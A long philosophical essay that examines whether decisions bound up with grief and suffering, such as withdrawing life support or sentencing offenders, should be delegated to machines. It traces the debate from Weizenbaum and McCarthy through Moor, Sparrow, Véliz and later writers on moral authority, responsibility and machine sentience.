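# Whether decisions bound up with memory, grief and suffering should be kept from machines

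## What is claimed, and where the dispute began

Some people hold that humans must make certain decisions because those decisions depend on memory, grief or suffering, and machines have none of these. The usual examples are whether to end a parent's life support, how severely to sentence an offender, and how to mourn and remember the dead. Others reply that a patient or a defendant has the most to gain from a good decision, and that insisting on a human does harm if a machine would decide better. Both positions took recognisable form in 1976, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Computer Power and Human Reason* and drew sharp replies within months.

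### A daughter, a ventilator and a program

In an invented case, a man of seventy-four has been unconscious and on a ventilator for three weeks after a stroke. His doctors do not expect him to wake, but they think the ventilator could keep him alive for a long time. He left no written instructions, so the hospital turns to his daughter as his surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who no longer can. The hospital also runs a program that uses his medical records, his old messages and the recorded choices of many other patients to predict what he would have wanted. It estimates an 85 per cent chance that he would want the ventilator switched off.

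The daughter may weigh that figure against what she remembers of her father, telephone his brother, and come to a view. This is assistance, because the machine's output is one input to a judgement that a person still makes. Alternatively, the hospital may have a rule to turn off the ventilator whenever the estimate passes 80 per cent. This is delegation, because the output determines what happens and no person judges the individual case. It is still delegation if the daughter signs the form because the figure is already on it and she is too tired to think.

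Genuine assistance also takes effort, which is one reason it tends to turn into delegation. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, observe that physicians who do not want to become "handmaidens" of a diagnostic system would have to confirm its conclusions through their own deliberation, which might leave them with more data to read than before. They add that philosophers have yet to examine properly how much weight machine advice should carry in our own medical deliberations. The view at issue here is mainly about delegation, so someone can hold it and still want the daughter to see the figure.

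The disagreement about delegation involves two different claims. The outcome claim is that whoever produces the better results for those affected should decide, whether human or machine. On this view, there is no reason to prefer either the daughter or the program until somebody measures how well each predicts what the father would have wanted. The constitutive claim is that a decision or act is what it is, or has its value, partly because a human being makes or does it. Suppose the daughter would have given the same answer as the program on the same afternoon, so that her father's fate is the same either way. Someone who holds only the outcome claim can find nothing missing when the hospital delegates, unless the daughter is worse off afterwards, since her distress is also an outcome. But on the constitutive claim, one can still object that a threshold on a screen has replaced the act of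 a daughter letting her father go.

The two claims are not exact opposites, because someone can consistently think that it matters who decides and that this consideration is outweighed when the machine is much more accurate. The stronger position, that no gain in accuracy could justify delegation, needs much more defence, especially when someone other than the decider suffers from the mistakes. If the daughter guesses wrongly, her father dies or survives against his wishes.

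The argument therefore changes with who makes the decision and whom it affects. Some decisions concern a person's own life and losses. The father might have signed a form years earlier leaving the matter to the program, and the daughter will have to decide how to mourn him. People make other decisions on someone else's behalf, as the daughter does at the bedside. Institutions also impose decisions on people, as a court does when it sentences a defendant, or as the hospital would if it withdrew the ventilator over the family's protest because another patient needed the bed. When a man hands over a choice about himself, delegation looks like a use of his freedom, and the objector has to explain what is wrong with it. A defendant has more natural grounds to complain about who decides, because he chose neither the judge nor the method. The daughter's position as surrogate is awkward because the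 decision is hers to make, yet she is supposed to make it in her father's interest and according to his values.

People who oppose delegating these decisions to machines give three reasons, which they often conflate. The first is that a machine lacks standing, meaning it is not entitled to make the decision even if it would decide well. The second is that the person affected is owed a human decision-maker. The third is that the decision is an act its maker must perform, so handing it over leaves it undone. An argument for one reason seldom supports another. Mourning, for instance, is the most likely example of an act that no one can do on another's behalf, yet nobody is owed a human mourner in the way that a defendant may be owed a human judge.

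### Weizenbaum's refusal and McCarthy's objections

Weizenbaum came to the subject through ELIZA, an early chatbot he released in 1966. As The New Republic recounts in *Does It Hold Up?*, ELIZA simulated a therapist with a set of rules and often simply restated the user's remark. Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, record that he was shocked when people wanted private conversations with so simple a program and therapists suggested automated therapy. He was therefore responding to a real proposal when he included psychiatrists alongside judges in his argument.

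Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, described the book in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Its central passage survives in the literature partly because *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) quotes it at length before disputing it. In that passage, Weizenbaum calls it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer. He does not deny that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and remarks that they can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than the most patient human being. But he argues that we ought not to give them such tasks. He allows that they may even reach correct decisions in some cases, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being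 should ...".

That concession about correct answers sets the passage apart from ordinary scepticism about computers. A good sentencing program would refute someone who predicts that machines will sentence badly. Weizenbaum gives up that prediction, at least for some cases, and still objects to letting machines decide. Throughout the book he also draws a related distinction between deciding and choosing. The Social Science Research Council's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as a computational activity that could eventually be programmed, and choosing as a product of judgement and what makes us human. On this scheme, sentencing and psychiatry call for choice.

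The passage does not explain the unacceptable "bases". Weizenbaum opens it by asking what could be more obvious than that a computer's intelligence is alien to authentic human concerns, and he offers little there to someone who does not find this obvious. He had to say more when John McCarthy, who worked at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and whose research the book criticised, circulated a hostile draft review in the spring of 1976.

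McCarthy had taken one of the book's main points to be that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied ever saying this; he had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued that a computer acquires knowledge from its experience of the world, which must differ from a human's, so its intelligence must remain alien with respect to a certain range of human affairs. A slide from the University of St Andrews, *What's the problem?*, gives his most concrete example: to know what it does to us to touch someone else's hand, one must at least have a hand. The physicist Daniel Greenberger quoted an even broader version of the claim in *Book-review complaint* (1977), a letter protesting that a target of the book should not have reviewed it: "Man faces problems no machine could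 possibly be made to face."

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered two days later with a counter-example. People who are deaf, mute and blind lack a great deal of ordinary experience and still develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. The example shows that a mind can lose several channels of experience and still understand other people, but not that it could lose all of them, since a deaf and blind child still gets hungry, has parents and will die. The 1976 exchange barely addressed the large question of how much of a human life history a judge of human affairs must share.

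The two men made more progress on psychotherapy. McCarthy could not see what objection there might be to a machine therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. He feared that therapy by machine would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects. He drew a comparison with surgeons, who need some distance to cut into living flesh but should still keep some sense of the patient as a whole person. A surgeon sometimes ends up seeing everyone, himself included, as something to cut and sew. Weizenbaum thought machine therapy would spread an image of what it is to be human that would do unacceptable harm to human culture, so he did not see how such a system could "cure" anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of the word.

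McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people at all, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. This wording changes the form of the argument. If damage to the patient's idea of himself means that the treatment has failed, then that damage is one of the results, and one can look for it. McCarthy proposed doing this by holding computer psychiatry to medicine's usual tests for efficacy and side effects. He had no candidate program to defend, and thought it premature to work on one until people understood mental processes better.

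On this reading, much of Weizenbaum's case against machine therapy is a claim about outcomes, with a longer list of outcomes. He said that machine therapy "necessarily" leads patients to see themselves as objects, but he gave no evidence for the necessity. A clinical trial could detect this change in patients, if it occurs, but would be much less useful for detecting a change in a whole culture's image of human beings, the harm that worried him most. McCarthy's proposal is too narrow here to answer the objection it was meant to meet.

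The judge is harder to absorb in this way, and McCarthy saw why. In the version of his review that Physics Today (1977) printed the following January, he complained that Weizenbaum rejected certain applications because they were "obscene", not because they would do harm or fail. He meant this as a criticism, but it also accurately describes a constitutive claim. McCarthy had already asked how obscenity was defined and how a graduate student in the field could be sure of not being guilty of it. The demand was fair, because anyone who proposes a prohibition that does not depend on results has to say what it does depend on. Otherwise nobody can tell a forbidden task from one that merely makes people uneasy.

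### Moor's reply

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, took up the question three years later without the personal quarrel. He first asked whether computers make decisions at all, and distinguished two senses of "decide". Deciding in the narrow sense is only arriving at a course of action, as one does when asked to pick any card. Deciding in the broad sense also includes finding out what the options are, evaluating them, and selecting one based on that evaluation. Moor cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program against the sceptic who says that computers decide only as a tossed coin does. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position with a polynomial whose terms stood for features of the board, and adjusted the weights of those terms as it played more games, until it beat a human champion. He argued that this is deciding in the broad sense, even if no human player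 would use a polynomial.

Consciousness did not seem essential to him, since people choose their clothes, or steer through heavy traffic while thinking of something else, without being aware of deciding anything. He also rejected the objection that people are the ones who decide and only use computers to do it. In his view, this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them, which depends on position and authority. Many people may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. He argued that people can delegate decision-making power to computers, and that they delegate control when they do.

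None of this counts against Weizenbaum, who had granted that computers can make judicial decisions. Under his distinction between deciding and choosing, the checkers program is deciding. The presidential example slightly supports him. A citizen who would govern better than the president does not therefore have the right to govern, so authority must come from something besides ability. Moor assumes that people who hold power can pass it to a machine, and does not ask which powers they are free to pass on. The daughter has authority over the ventilator because of her relationship to the patient. The question about standing is whether she can transfer that authority to a program, and she might not be able to, however capable the program was.

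Moor was mainly interested in competence, which he treated as an empirical question. The artificial intelligence researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had forecast in 1958 that machines would, in the visible future, handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had judged further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor thought the evidence supported neither view, and that for most kinds of decision people would have to find out case by case whether computers could one day match human beings.

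How to judge a decision maker's competence depends on how clear the standards are. Under clear standards, every decision or series of decisions is plainly right or wrong. A man who bets on horses can be judged by his record, and if he keeps winning, it hardly matters that he cannot explain his picks. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions cannot be classified this way. No one can count how many of a professor's grades are "correct" or "incorrect", but one can examine the reasons given for each. The fuzzier the standards, the more the assessment must rely on such justifications. Moor's example of a machine that could provide them was MYCIN, a program of over 200 rules that recommended antimicrobial drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

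The ventilator decision has elements of both. Whether the father would have refused further treatment may have a true answer. No one can ask him now, but one can check a program's record on patients who can still speak. Whether his daughter ought to let him go is less clear-cut, and one would want reasons for the answer. "Eighty-five per cent of men like him" is a reason of a kind, but she might fairly think that a remark he made at his own mother's deathbed bears more closely on him.

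Moor then applied these tools to the passage about judges and psychiatrists. He read Weizenbaum as saying that computers are outsiders to human affairs, much as people may be outsiders to a foreign culture, and that an outsider's bases for decision must be inappropriate. Moor objected that this mistakes a lack of information for a lack of competence. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in a tribe that has never known modern medicine, and a computer that never gets an infection may be very good at making decisions about infections. Moor argued that Weizenbaum had not shown that a computer's bases must be unacceptable, whether "bases" means the machine's internal operation or the justifications it could give. A computer might conceivably support its sentencing decisions with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Moor said that this may never happen,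 but that it is not a necessary truth that it won't.

Moor's argument succeeds against the words "always and necessarily", but it is a weaker answer to the whole position, partly because of its examples. Bacteria respond to a drug or they do not, whoever prescribed it, so for infections an outsider's knowledge is nearly all that anyone wants. The visiting physician also shares illness, fear and death with the people he treats. In the same passage, Moor admits that there may be good reasons not to give outsiders the power to make some decisions, though he does not say what those reasons are. Weizenbaum's defenders could accept everything Moor says about competence and base their case on that admission.

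Moor next considered three general rules for limiting computers, which he called "dubious maxims". He thought each had some merit but none was adequate.

| Maxim: computers should never make decisions that … | What speaks for it | Moor's counter-case |
|---|---|---|
| humans want to make | People enjoy the freedom of running their own lives; a computer that chose which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion | A computer whose diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives |
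| humans can make more competently | No one wants the worse decider in matters of life and death | Factory work or long space travel so dull or dangerous that sparing people is worth some loss of competence |
| humans cannot override | Fear of machines taking control | Computer-driven cars that greatly reduce deaths, where accidents soar whenever people intervene |

The counter-cases work against the maxims as he words them, but none of the three maxims is quite what Weizenbaum held. The maxim about what humans want comes closest, but it bases the human claim to decide on pleasure and freedom. A daughter may dread the decision about the ventilator and wish somebody would take it from her, yet still believe that it is hers to make.

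Moor recommended replacing the maxims with an instrumental view, in which we determine for each situation whether a computer decider would better promote our values and accomplish our goals. He derived one exception from this view, which is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or the priorities among them. His examples of such goals were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. He argued that these are the ultimate norms by which we judge any decision, so we could not check a machine's choice of them against anything further, and that we want computers to work for our ends. Moor thought we would lose little by making this exception, because basic values stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them.

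Moor's exception may cover more than he supposed. Human life and the reduction of suffering are both on his list, and in the ventilator case they conflict. If the father had already ranked them for himself, a program that applied his ranking would be serving his ends, and the exception would not apply. If he never had, whoever decides about the ventilator also decides which comes first, at least for him. A sentencing judge who weighs mercy against public safety is often in the same position. Moor could answer that people should set general priorities and let the machine apply them. That works where the priorities are precise enough to yield an answer, but they usually aren't in the hardest cases, which are the ones people have in mind when they say that a human being must decide.

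Moor shared one of Weizenbaum's worries. The computers he discussed are not persons. They cause things to happen, but they bear no legal or moral responsibility and cannot be sued. People therefore have a continuing duty to ask what a machine is competent to do, how that competence has been demonstrated, and why, given our basic values, it is better to use the machine than a person. He gave the example of a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided to lay off 20 per cent of the staff, when it has only worked out which fifth of the employees have the least seniority. He warned that economic pressure can easily undermine the duty to ask these questions. He also thought that it could be dehumanising either for computers to make decisions that people should make or for people to keep making decisions that they should have left to computers.

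This duty applies to the choice of who or what decides, and does not fully cover each decision that follows. The hospital's managers could fulfil it completely, by running careful trials and publishing an error rate, without anyone having judged whether this man's ventilator should be turned off. Moor need not see that as a defect if patients as a group do better, but it is the whole objection of those who hold the constitutive claim.

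Moor's framework does have a place for the complaint. When he asks why, given our basic goals and values, a machine would decide better, someone can answer that it would not, because people value having a daughter decide as an end in itself. On Moor's terms, we would then weigh this value against accuracy and lives saved, and it could be outweighed. Weizenbaum would not have weighed it at all, though apart from the charge of obscenity he gave McCarthy very little reason for refusing to.

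## Whether someone who has never suffered can have moral authority

Weizenbaum never explained why a machine's grounds for judging human affairs should be unacceptable even when its answers are right. Several philosophers have since tried to explain it by what a machine's existence lacks. A machine has no parents to lose and no past to regret, and they think this bears on its moral authority however accurate it is. Moor's question about whether an outsider could be competent is, for them, mostly beside the point. As an argument against delegation, the reasoning has five steps:

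1. A moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it, and nobody else can resolve it on that person's behalf.
2. How much weight someone's moral word deserves depends partly on the life that person has led.
3. A machine has no life in which it could lose someone, grieve or feel remorse.
4. A machine's moral word therefore has no authority.
5. Whatever has no moral authority has no standing to decide.

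In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita to defend versions of the first four steps. He does not argue for the fifth, but anyone who wants to keep the program out of decisions about the ventilator needs it.

### Adam and the moral machine

Sparrow's main thought experiment, "Life-support", closely resembles the daughter's case. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though in his own life he has often put those close to him first. He left no concrete instructions, and Adam is his only child. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will most likely die and his organs could save three other people. If they continue, he will most likely live another decade with a reduced quality of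 life. Adam loves his father and does not know what to do. A friend tells him about a phone app that has learned from ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists, and can reproduce the advice a panel of experts would give with astounding accuracy. Adam installs it, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night.

Sparrow compares Adam with two other men. Brian struggles with compound interest and uses an app to work out what a mortgage would cost him. Charles takes his car, which is making a funny noise, to a garage a friend recommends and acts on the engineer's diagnosis without further thought. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow, and if the advice is wrong, each can tell himself that he acted sensibly. Sparrow expects most readers to see Adam's behaviour as a caricature of moral reasoning. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be about his own decision, and having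 used the best advice available will not console him.

Sparrow explains the difference this way. In mathematics or engineering, any consideration that counts for one person counts for everyone, so somebody else can do the reasoning, but a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person. He thinks the answer is still more than a matter of opinion, since otherwise Adam would have nothing to be torn about. He also accepts that Adam can seek advice. Asking for it can show that he takes the matter seriously, and much of what he might ask, such as how well his father would live, is factual. But Adam has to make the choice himself, and we judge how he reasons as well as what he decides. Sparrow follows Gaita in holding that shallow or sentimental thinking about such a choice is itself a way of being wrong, whereas in engineering it would only be a cause of error.

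The example contains several faults, so it is hard to tell which one readers are reacting to. Adam barely thinks, the app knows little about Zack, and Adam feels no unease afterwards. Sparrow's objection would apply equally if Adam had handed the whole matter to a committee of wise and experienced people and felt just as little unease. If a dilemma belongs to one person, it belongs to no other human either, so this premise gives no special reason to exclude machines. The premise also fits courts poorly, because any of several judges might have received a given case, and if one falls ill another takes over. Sparrow could reply that the judge who passes sentence must still answer for it personally, but that is a point about responsibility and leaves open how she reached the sentence.

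Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, tries to reverse the intuition by changing the machine. In this version, an AI called Hal has recorded and analysed so much of Adam's life that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is terribly distressed, cannot make up his mind and is running out of time. He considers flipping a coin, but that seems too frivolous. He knows his father better than anyone else does, so he asks himself who knows Adam best, and Hal offers to help. Adam consults it, aware that there is no perfect answer and that he alone will be responsible. Gogoshin thinks that this Adam does not invite moral criticism, and it is hard to disagree.

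However, this Adam is using assistance, and Sparrow already allows him to ask others about facts, although what Adam would choose is an unusual kind of fact when he has not yet chosen. If he reads Hal's prediction and recognises his own view in it, he has made the decision. If he follows it only because Hal predicted it, his obedience makes the prediction true, and he is in much the same position as the man with the app.

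### Having something to say

Sparrow's more distinctive claim is that whether moral words deserve attention depends on who says them. Gaita observes that some people have something to say on a subject and others don't, even if they use the same sentence. Sparrow says that a speaker who has something to say "stands behind" the words, and that the speaker's life gives the words weight. His example is a sentiment that is profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal on a tea towel. Anyone can explain how to calculate expected utility, but such advice often fails to move people. The most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar dilemma.

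He argues that a machine falls short here because it has no life that could show its understanding, and no face or body through which others could tell whether it is serious or glib. We could not tell a wise machine from a foolish one, so he concludes that neither word applies. At most, it can advise us as a book does. Even this comparison may be generous, because a reader who trusts a memoir of grief is trusting the person who wrote it. A chatbot may have learned from a thousand such memoirs, but when it combines them into a new sentence, no person is speaking from experience.

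Gogoshin answers that someone might read a moral message on a tea towel, know nothing about who put it there, think it over and decide to live by it. This is true. A speaker's experience matters most when we have to take advice on trust and have no better evidence. The daughter can see for herself whether "sit with him even if he cannot hear you" is right, so the source makes little difference. She cannot check "you will regret this less than you fear" that evening, so she has good reason to care whether the speaker has been through it. Even then, a survey of bereaved relatives might support the same sentence.

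Crockett (2026), in *What AI Can't Know*, is more concerned with how people become wise. The essay, published in the Buddhist magazine Lion's Roar, responds to attempts to build Buddhist ethics into chatbots and to make digital avatars of teachers. Crockett argues that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, that people cultivate it "warm hand to warm hand", and that nobody can program compassion. Crockett describes lying in the grass with a teacher, Roshi Joan Halifax, a few days before an operation on Halifax's failing heart, and then worrying for weeks about having been too distracted to be present. A chatbot cannot be someone the student is afraid of losing, even if it can recite the teaching that nothing lasts. The scene is a good illustration of one way to learn that teaching, but it doesn't show that this is the only way.

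Crockett also concedes that people are forgetful, rash and ruled by their fears and desires, while AI systems have no bodily temptations. According to *Compassion at the Frontier*, a newsletter's account of a panel discussion, Crockett has said that arguments for replacing therapists with chatbots treat compassion as "hard work we'd rather avoid". The worry is partly about outcomes, since people who stop practising compassion may become worse at it.

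None of these writers says how much someone must have suffered. A doctor of twenty-six whose parents and grandparents are all alive may have to tell a patient's daughter what will happen when the ventilator stops, and recommend a course of action. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a general sense of pleasure and pain is enough for a competent moral agent, and this would cover the doctor. Similar experience helps, and people in difficulty often take special comfort from others who have been through something like it. But someone who has never given birth can still empathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain.

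This answer admits the young doctor and excludes the machine, but it bases authority on a capacity instead of a life history. The widow down the corridor still has more to say about grief than the doctor does, but that no longer affects who may act. The daughter may never have lost anyone before either, yet a stranger who has buried both parents has no claim to decide in her place. Among humans, at least, the right to decide depends mostly on relationships and official roles, and little on how much anyone has suffered.

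Suffering can also distort judgement. A doctor who watched her father linger on a ventilator may be too quick to recommend taking someone else's father off one. English and American courts let victims describe what a crime did to them but do not let them set the sentence, and a judge whose son was murdered would not try the killer. In effect, those courts treat suffering as a reason to listen to someone and sometimes as a reason not to let that person decide. Sparrow can accept this, because he counts sentimentality and meanness as moral faults and does not think that pain alone makes anyone wise. On his account, moral authority depends on what people have made of their experience, which is much harder to establish than whether they had it.

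Some evidence suggests that lacking emotion also damages judgement. MacCleery (2026), in *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People*, recounts the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that mediates emotion. Many of them could still analyse a problem, weigh evidence and explain the trade-offs, but could not reach a good decision, or any decision at all. MacCleery takes this to show that reasoning without feeling leads to poor decisions. It does show this about people, whose brains normally use emotional signals to settle a choice, but a program that never relied on such signals would not necessarily fail in the same way. Testing the program would show whether it decides badly.

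### Moral zombies and the right reasons

In her own case against machines, Véliz asks whether something that feels nothing could be a moral agent, meaning roughly a source of action that can deserve praise or blame. Her case does not depend on anyone's life history. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without experiences. Véliz imagines a moral zombie that gives to charity, betrays its friends and otherwise behaves as moral agents do, while feeling nothing. She thinks algorithms resemble such creatures, although they match us only in some tasks.

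Most accounts of moral agency require autonomy, moral responsibility or both. Véliz takes eight senses of autonomy from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and sets aside six of them as tests of moral agency. She rejects acting without anyone's help, for instance, because a tornado can do that. She argues that the other two, governing oneself and responding to reasons, require things to matter to the agent. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back, but it has never felt pain, so it is unclear that her pain was its reason for moving.

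Véliz sees the same difficulty with responsibility, because answering to others for harming them requires some sense of what harm feels like, and nobody can really punish a thing that values nothing. She follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, and a system that feels nothing has at most a list of values with numbers attached.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had already offered a related pair of objections to autonomous weapons. They argued that a machine cannot replicate human moral judgement, because no set of rules captures it, and that even if a machine's decisions were as good as ours or better, it would not be making them for the right reasons. Better performance might overcome the first objection but not the second.

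An act done for the wrong reasons, or for none, can be less admirable without being worse for the person it affects. A patient has little reason to complain if a surgeon operates well out of vanity. Likewise, the daughter's reasons for stopping treatment may give her act a moral quality that the program's output lacks, but if both reach the same decision, the outcome for her father is the same. The objection is stronger when people care about the motive as well as the result, as a defendant asking for mercy may.

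A functionalist about morality would say that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. Véliz replies first that a programmer can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons. A machine instructed not to make people cry would wrongly avoid vaccinating a child, and adding an exception for vaccinations would still leave it following a proxy. The example is dated, since a present-day chatbot can readily explain why the child should have the injection. The general point may still hold, but it is now a prediction that such systems will fail in unfamiliar cases. Her second reply is that if we blame algorithms, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That is a good practical reason not to treat machines as moral agents, but it is not evidence that they could never be moral agents.

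Véliz is more convincing when she argues that greater intelligence would not be enough for moral agency. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what others think is right, yet they show no genuine remorse. Following the philosopher Neil Levy, she does not regard them as full moral agents. Since psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, she holds that sentience, the capacity for such feelings, is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient.

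Gogoshin doubts that remorse is necessary. In Gogoshin's view, most moral mistakes come from weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention, and a machine might be better than a person at following its own advice. It might also detect what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse. Gogoshin presents this only as a possibility. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests how part of it might work: a useful military robot would have to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. Such a robot could correct its behaviour, which is part of what remorse does for people, but it would not be sorry, which is what matters to Sparrow and Véliz.

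In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) argues that full moral competence depends on moral sensitivity, a practical skill of noticing what matters in a situation, which can't be reduced to rules. People learn this skill from examples because they share a form of life, and Graff thinks machines are unlikely to acquire it fully. But Graff also thinks that limited "functionally moral systems" may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity plays a smaller part.

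If this is right, the usual examples have to be judged separately. Sentencing under detailed guidelines looks closest to the kind of area Graff has in mind, and mourning looks furthest from it. The ventilator case falls somewhere between because it mixes fact and judgement. This is awkward for opponents of delegation, because the defendant has the most natural grounds to complain about a machine but may face the one for which moral sensitivity is least necessary.

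### Who vouches for the machine

Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm and there seems to be nobody it is fair to blame. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a similar gap opens whenever people treat a machine's output as testimony.

Their argument relies on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire has not really asserted it, because he does not understand that he should grab his favourite toy and run. A parrot trained to squawk "that is red" at red things has not made a judgement either. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but only as we would from a measuring instrument. Sparrow and Flenady put AI outputs in the same class. They remark that ChatGPT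 cannot stop when a light turns red. A driverless car can, so their case must rest on the further claim that nobody could hold the machine responsible if it failed to stop.

On this account, an output can justify a belief or an action only if some person vouches for it. Someone at the hospital, the manufacturer or a regulator must therefore answer for the 85 per cent on the daughter's screen. That person need not be able to explain how the program works. It may be enough to have watched it perform reliably over time and to have a record of sound judgement among the relevant peers. Even then, the output is never fully justified, because the community can always decide later that it was wrong to rely on the machine.

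A careful institution can meet this condition, as it can meet Moor's duty to check a machine's competence, without anyone judging the individual patient. Sparrow and Flenady note that when soldiers routinely attack whatever targets a machine lists, its use is no less troubling than if it fired by itself. The exhausted daughter who signs the form is in a similar position. But in both cases the problem is that the person at the end of the process has stopped thinking, which could also happen with a list that a human colleague drew up.

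### If machines feel, or if nobody can tell

All of this assumes that machines feel nothing. Véliz admitted in 2021 that she could not prove this, just as she could not prove that rocks feel nothing. She put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient.

Some of the people who build AI systems now treat whether those systems can suffer as an open question. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside The Box* (2026) reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican in May about what his team had found inside the company's Claude models. He described internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and said that he did not know what this meant. The event was held for Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which denies that such systems have experiences or feel joy or pain. In *The Mythology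 Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) considers consciousness more likely a property of life than of computation. The head of Microsoft's AI business argues in Mint's *Why AI developers should not create systems trained to claim human attributes* that feelings emerge from neurochemistry. Opioids change the experience of pain by binding to receptors in the body, and he thinks simulated pain has no equivalent. He also says that Anthropic's training leads Claude to make convincing statements about its own distress.

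Both companies have a commercial interest in how people see their products, and as Jefferson Public Radio points out, only the companies that sell these models can look inside them. Olah's evidence does at least go beyond a model's output about itself. But a moral zombie would also have a state that functions like grief, so finding one in a model does not show that the model feels anything.

If a machine could feel, Véliz would lose her main reason for denying that it was a moral agent, though it might still lack something else that agency requires. A dog can suffer, and perhaps mourn, but it has no standing to decide about the ventilator. Sparrow would still object, because he thinks no amount of output could show whether a machine was really remorseful. He says we could credit it with remorse only if its expressions and its place in our daily lives gave it the same moral reality as a person,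 and he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was a machine at all. A moral zombie might well pass that test while feeling nothing, so Sparrow and Véliz might disagree about it, although they agree about existing machines.

A machine that could feel remorse could also be harmed by having to make these decisions. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Rabbi Mois Navon said after one of Anthropic's meetings with religious scholars that if the models were conscious and working for free, the company was creating slaves. A hospital with a machine that could grieve for patients would have to ask whether it was fair to make the machine grieve every day.

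No one currently knows whether machines have experiences. Someone who wants to trust a machine's advice because it speaks from experience needs to know that it has had experiences. Someone who wants to prohibit delegation because machines feel nothing can no longer treat that premise as certain. But a hospital that uses a program as an instrument, with a tested record and a person to vouch for it, does not need to know either way.

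### Whose word counts and who may decide

The weakest step is the last, from having no moral authority to having no standing to decide. Hospitals do not test relatives for wisdom or remorse before accepting them as surrogates. A callous son may have nothing worthwhile to say about death and still be the person entitled to decide. Sparrow himself accepts that machines will act in ethically charged situations and that their choices may have better or worse consequences. He concludes that designers and users must bear the responsibility and that, where the stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use AI, which is well short of a general prohibition.

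Suppose the hospital's director adopts the 80 per cent rule after careful trials and publicly accepts the blame for every mistake the program makes. She can suffer and feel remorse, so the objection that a machine's life is empty does not apply to her. One might still object that she never met the father and has taken a decision away from his daughter, but the same would be true if she decided every case herself without a computer.

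The argument does support a limit on who has moral authority. The program's answer may be good evidence of what the daughter's father would probably have wanted, but it has no authority to tell her whether she may let him die, and she should still consider that question herself even if it says yes. The argument also supports requiring that a person be responsible for each use of the machine. To limit who may decide, its defenders would need a further premise about what the decider owes the person affected, for instance that a defendant is entitled to a judge who could one day be on trial too.

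## Whether the person affected is owed a human decider

A person affected by a decision may have their own complaint about who made it. Two invented cases illustrate this. A man of thirty has pleaded guilty to two robberies and is waiting to hear his sentence. A woman with advanced lung cancer has asked her insurer to pay for a drug that might give her another year, and the insurer has refused because it does not expect her to benefit. In each case a program made the decision, and a panel of experienced people with the same file would have reached the same answer. Neither person can complain of a mistake, but they might still object that no human decided.

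### Recognition and moral weight

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that the person affected would be right to object to a machine making the decision. She starts from existing relationships. A judge owes the defendant in her courtroom justice and respect because of her role, and a doctor owes his patients care. Her argument differs from the usual worry about responsibility gaps because in her cases someone already has the duty and has passed it to a machine. She thinks something is lost even when the machine gets the answer right.

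Susienka argues that a machine's sentence would deny the robber recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to someone simply as a person, whatever their merits. Darwall contrasted it with appraisal respect, the esteem people earn through character or achievement. The robber may have forfeited some esteem, but he is still entitled to recognition. Susienka holds that he receives it only if someone else sees him and takes him seriously as a moral equal, and that this requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of his sentence.

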